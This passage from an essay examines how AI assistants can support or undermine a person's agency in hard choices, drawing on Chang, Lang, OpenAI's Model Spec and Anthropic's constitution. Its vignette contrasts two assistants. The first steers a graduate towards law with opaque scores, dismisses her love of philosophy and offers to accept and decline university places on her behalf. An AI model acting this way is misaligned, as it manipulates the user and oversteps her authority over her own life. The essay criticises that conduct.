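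This fits awkwardly with Chang's account of commitment. Suppose the graduate talks about philosophy for a year, then one day commits to the security of law. According to Chang, no reason guides a person in committing to one feature over another, so the graduate may have no explanation to give. Lang's assistant could easily mistake her commitment for a loss of nerve. Lang accepts that people sometimes can't say why they value something new, and he asks them to justify only the claim that their values have changed. But in unclear cases he would have the assistant keep its old model of her, so it might go on advising her as if she still wanted to be a philosopher. It would do better to ask her once whether she is frightened or has made up her mind, and then accept her answer.

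Lang also worries about "value hijacking", in which a user who thinks the assistant knows her better than she knows herself accepts a false claim about what she values, then makes it true by living accordingly. If the graduate's assistant keeps describing her as someone who needs security, she may become that person. Lang expects the risk to be greatest for people who consult an assistant constantly, are isolated, or are easily influenced.

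He would let users decide how strongly their assistant may influence them, and by default the assistant would keep to plainly worded facts. He also points out that advertisers, friends and family already influence our values. But an advertiser doesn't usually have a detailed model of the person you hope to become, and your friends probably disagree about who that is. The cautious default also has a drawback, because an assistant that keeps to neutral facts can't ask a user whether she is making excuses.

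Neither Koralus nor Lang reports a test of his design. Koralus cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. This is encouraging for questions of fact, but it doesn't show that an AI can help someone choose between two good careers without steering her. Lang describes a language model trained on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Readers could not reliably tell its answers from Dennett's own. But most people leave much less writing to learn from than Dennett did, and imitating someone's views is different from helping him revise them. The nearest support for these designs comes from the experiments on fractions, in which people who asked for hints did better.

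### What the companies tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026, explaining in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. One of the new version's five core values is to facilitate human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

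In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage directly relevant to the graduate's case. OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, or that a harder option would better serve her deeper commitments. But it should not treat its forecast of what she might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Chang has much the same objection to machines that predict our commitments, though OpenAI's rule doesn't depend on her theory of reasons.

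The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. It allows people to rely on Claude for some tasks, such as coding they can't do themselves, but treats it as important whether, on reflection, they would endorse this reliance. TechCrunch's *Anthropic revises Claude's 'Constitution,' and hints at chatbot consciousness* quotes a further instruction to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests.

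The OpenAI passage is about a model that puts its own judgement in place of the user's, while Anthropic's test of reliance also covers a user who *wants* the model to take over. If the graduate asks Claude to choose her career, Claude should consider whether she would later be glad she had asked. Many people wouldn't be, though someone who had spent months in misery over the choice might. The test works less well for a person who has relied on an assistant for years. If the practice argument is right, her ability to reflect will have weakened too, and she may endorse an arrangement she would once have rejected.

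Both companies' rules are also easier to apply when reflection would show the user what to do. Someone who waits an hour before sending an angry email will usually see that she shouldn't send it. But the graduate may reflect fully and still find neither career better. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

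OpenAI also limits how far a model should act on its own moral views. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which describes an earlier version of the spec, says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal and not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. It gives respect for human autonomy as one reason. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog hopes for nearly the opposite and approves of how Anthropic's constitution handles moral truth. Mowshowitz sees a similar contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character.

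An AI may not follow the rules its developer publishes for it. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Anthropic likewise accepts in its announcement *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude may not always live up to the constitution's ideals.

### The graduate asks two assistants

The graduate has to answer both universities by Friday. On Sunday, she copies the notes from her yellow pad into an AI assistant and asks which career is best for her.

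The assistant replies within seconds that law is the better fit, with a score of 81 against 74. It explains that she listed financial security first and mentioned her parents four times. When she objects that she loves philosophy, it answers that plenty of lawyers read philosophy in the evenings, and that people with her profile are more satisfied in law at thirty-five. It then offers to accept the law place and decline the other so that she can stop worrying, and she types "OK".

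Everything the assistant told her about lawyers may be true, but its scores depend on weights it never showed her. It took those weights from the order of her list, which she may have written in no particular order. Average satisfaction at thirty-five is only one part of what makes a career good for her. When she mentioned what she cared about most, the assistant treated it as an obstacle to the answer it had already given.

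Ji (2026) describes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* how AI can preserve the outward signs of a momentous choice while the person drifts. The graduate asked a question, raised an objection, heard a reply and agreed. If anyone asks her next year, she will probably say that she thought it over and chose law. Ji also warns that a score can make a future look more settled than it is, and that people with little money or few trusted guides are least able to recover from a mistake.

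Suppose she had used a different assistant. It begins by asking what she means by "best" and whether anyone depends on her income, which nobody does. It tells her the range of salaries in both careers and how uncertain an academic job would be. It also points out that the law school would let her defer for a year, which she had missed. It then asks whether a slightly higher salary would settle the matter for law. She says no, and a slightly larger grant wouldn't settle it for philosophy either. The assistant tells her that neither career looks better based on what she has said, though it may be missing something. It suggests that she spend an afternoon at a law firm and talk to a doctoral student who is short of money.

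Tired by now, she asks the AI just to tell her. It replies that it can pick one if she likes, but its pick won't show which career is better. It asks whether she could stand behind security during a dull year at a firm, and whether she could stand behind excitement during a year without funding, but she closes the laptop without answering. It asked both questions because either one alone would have pushed her towards the other career.

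On Thursday she comes back and says she is going to be a philosopher. The assistant checks the deadline and helps her write to both universities, without congratulating her on choosing correctly or asking her to defend her choice.

An assistant can leave a choice with someone and still give its opinion. If the philosophy course had been about to close, the second assistant should have said at once that law was the better option, instead of asking a series of open questions. If she had preferred to leave the matter to chance, it could also have picked for her at random, like Villiger's coin toss, as long as it told her it had done so.
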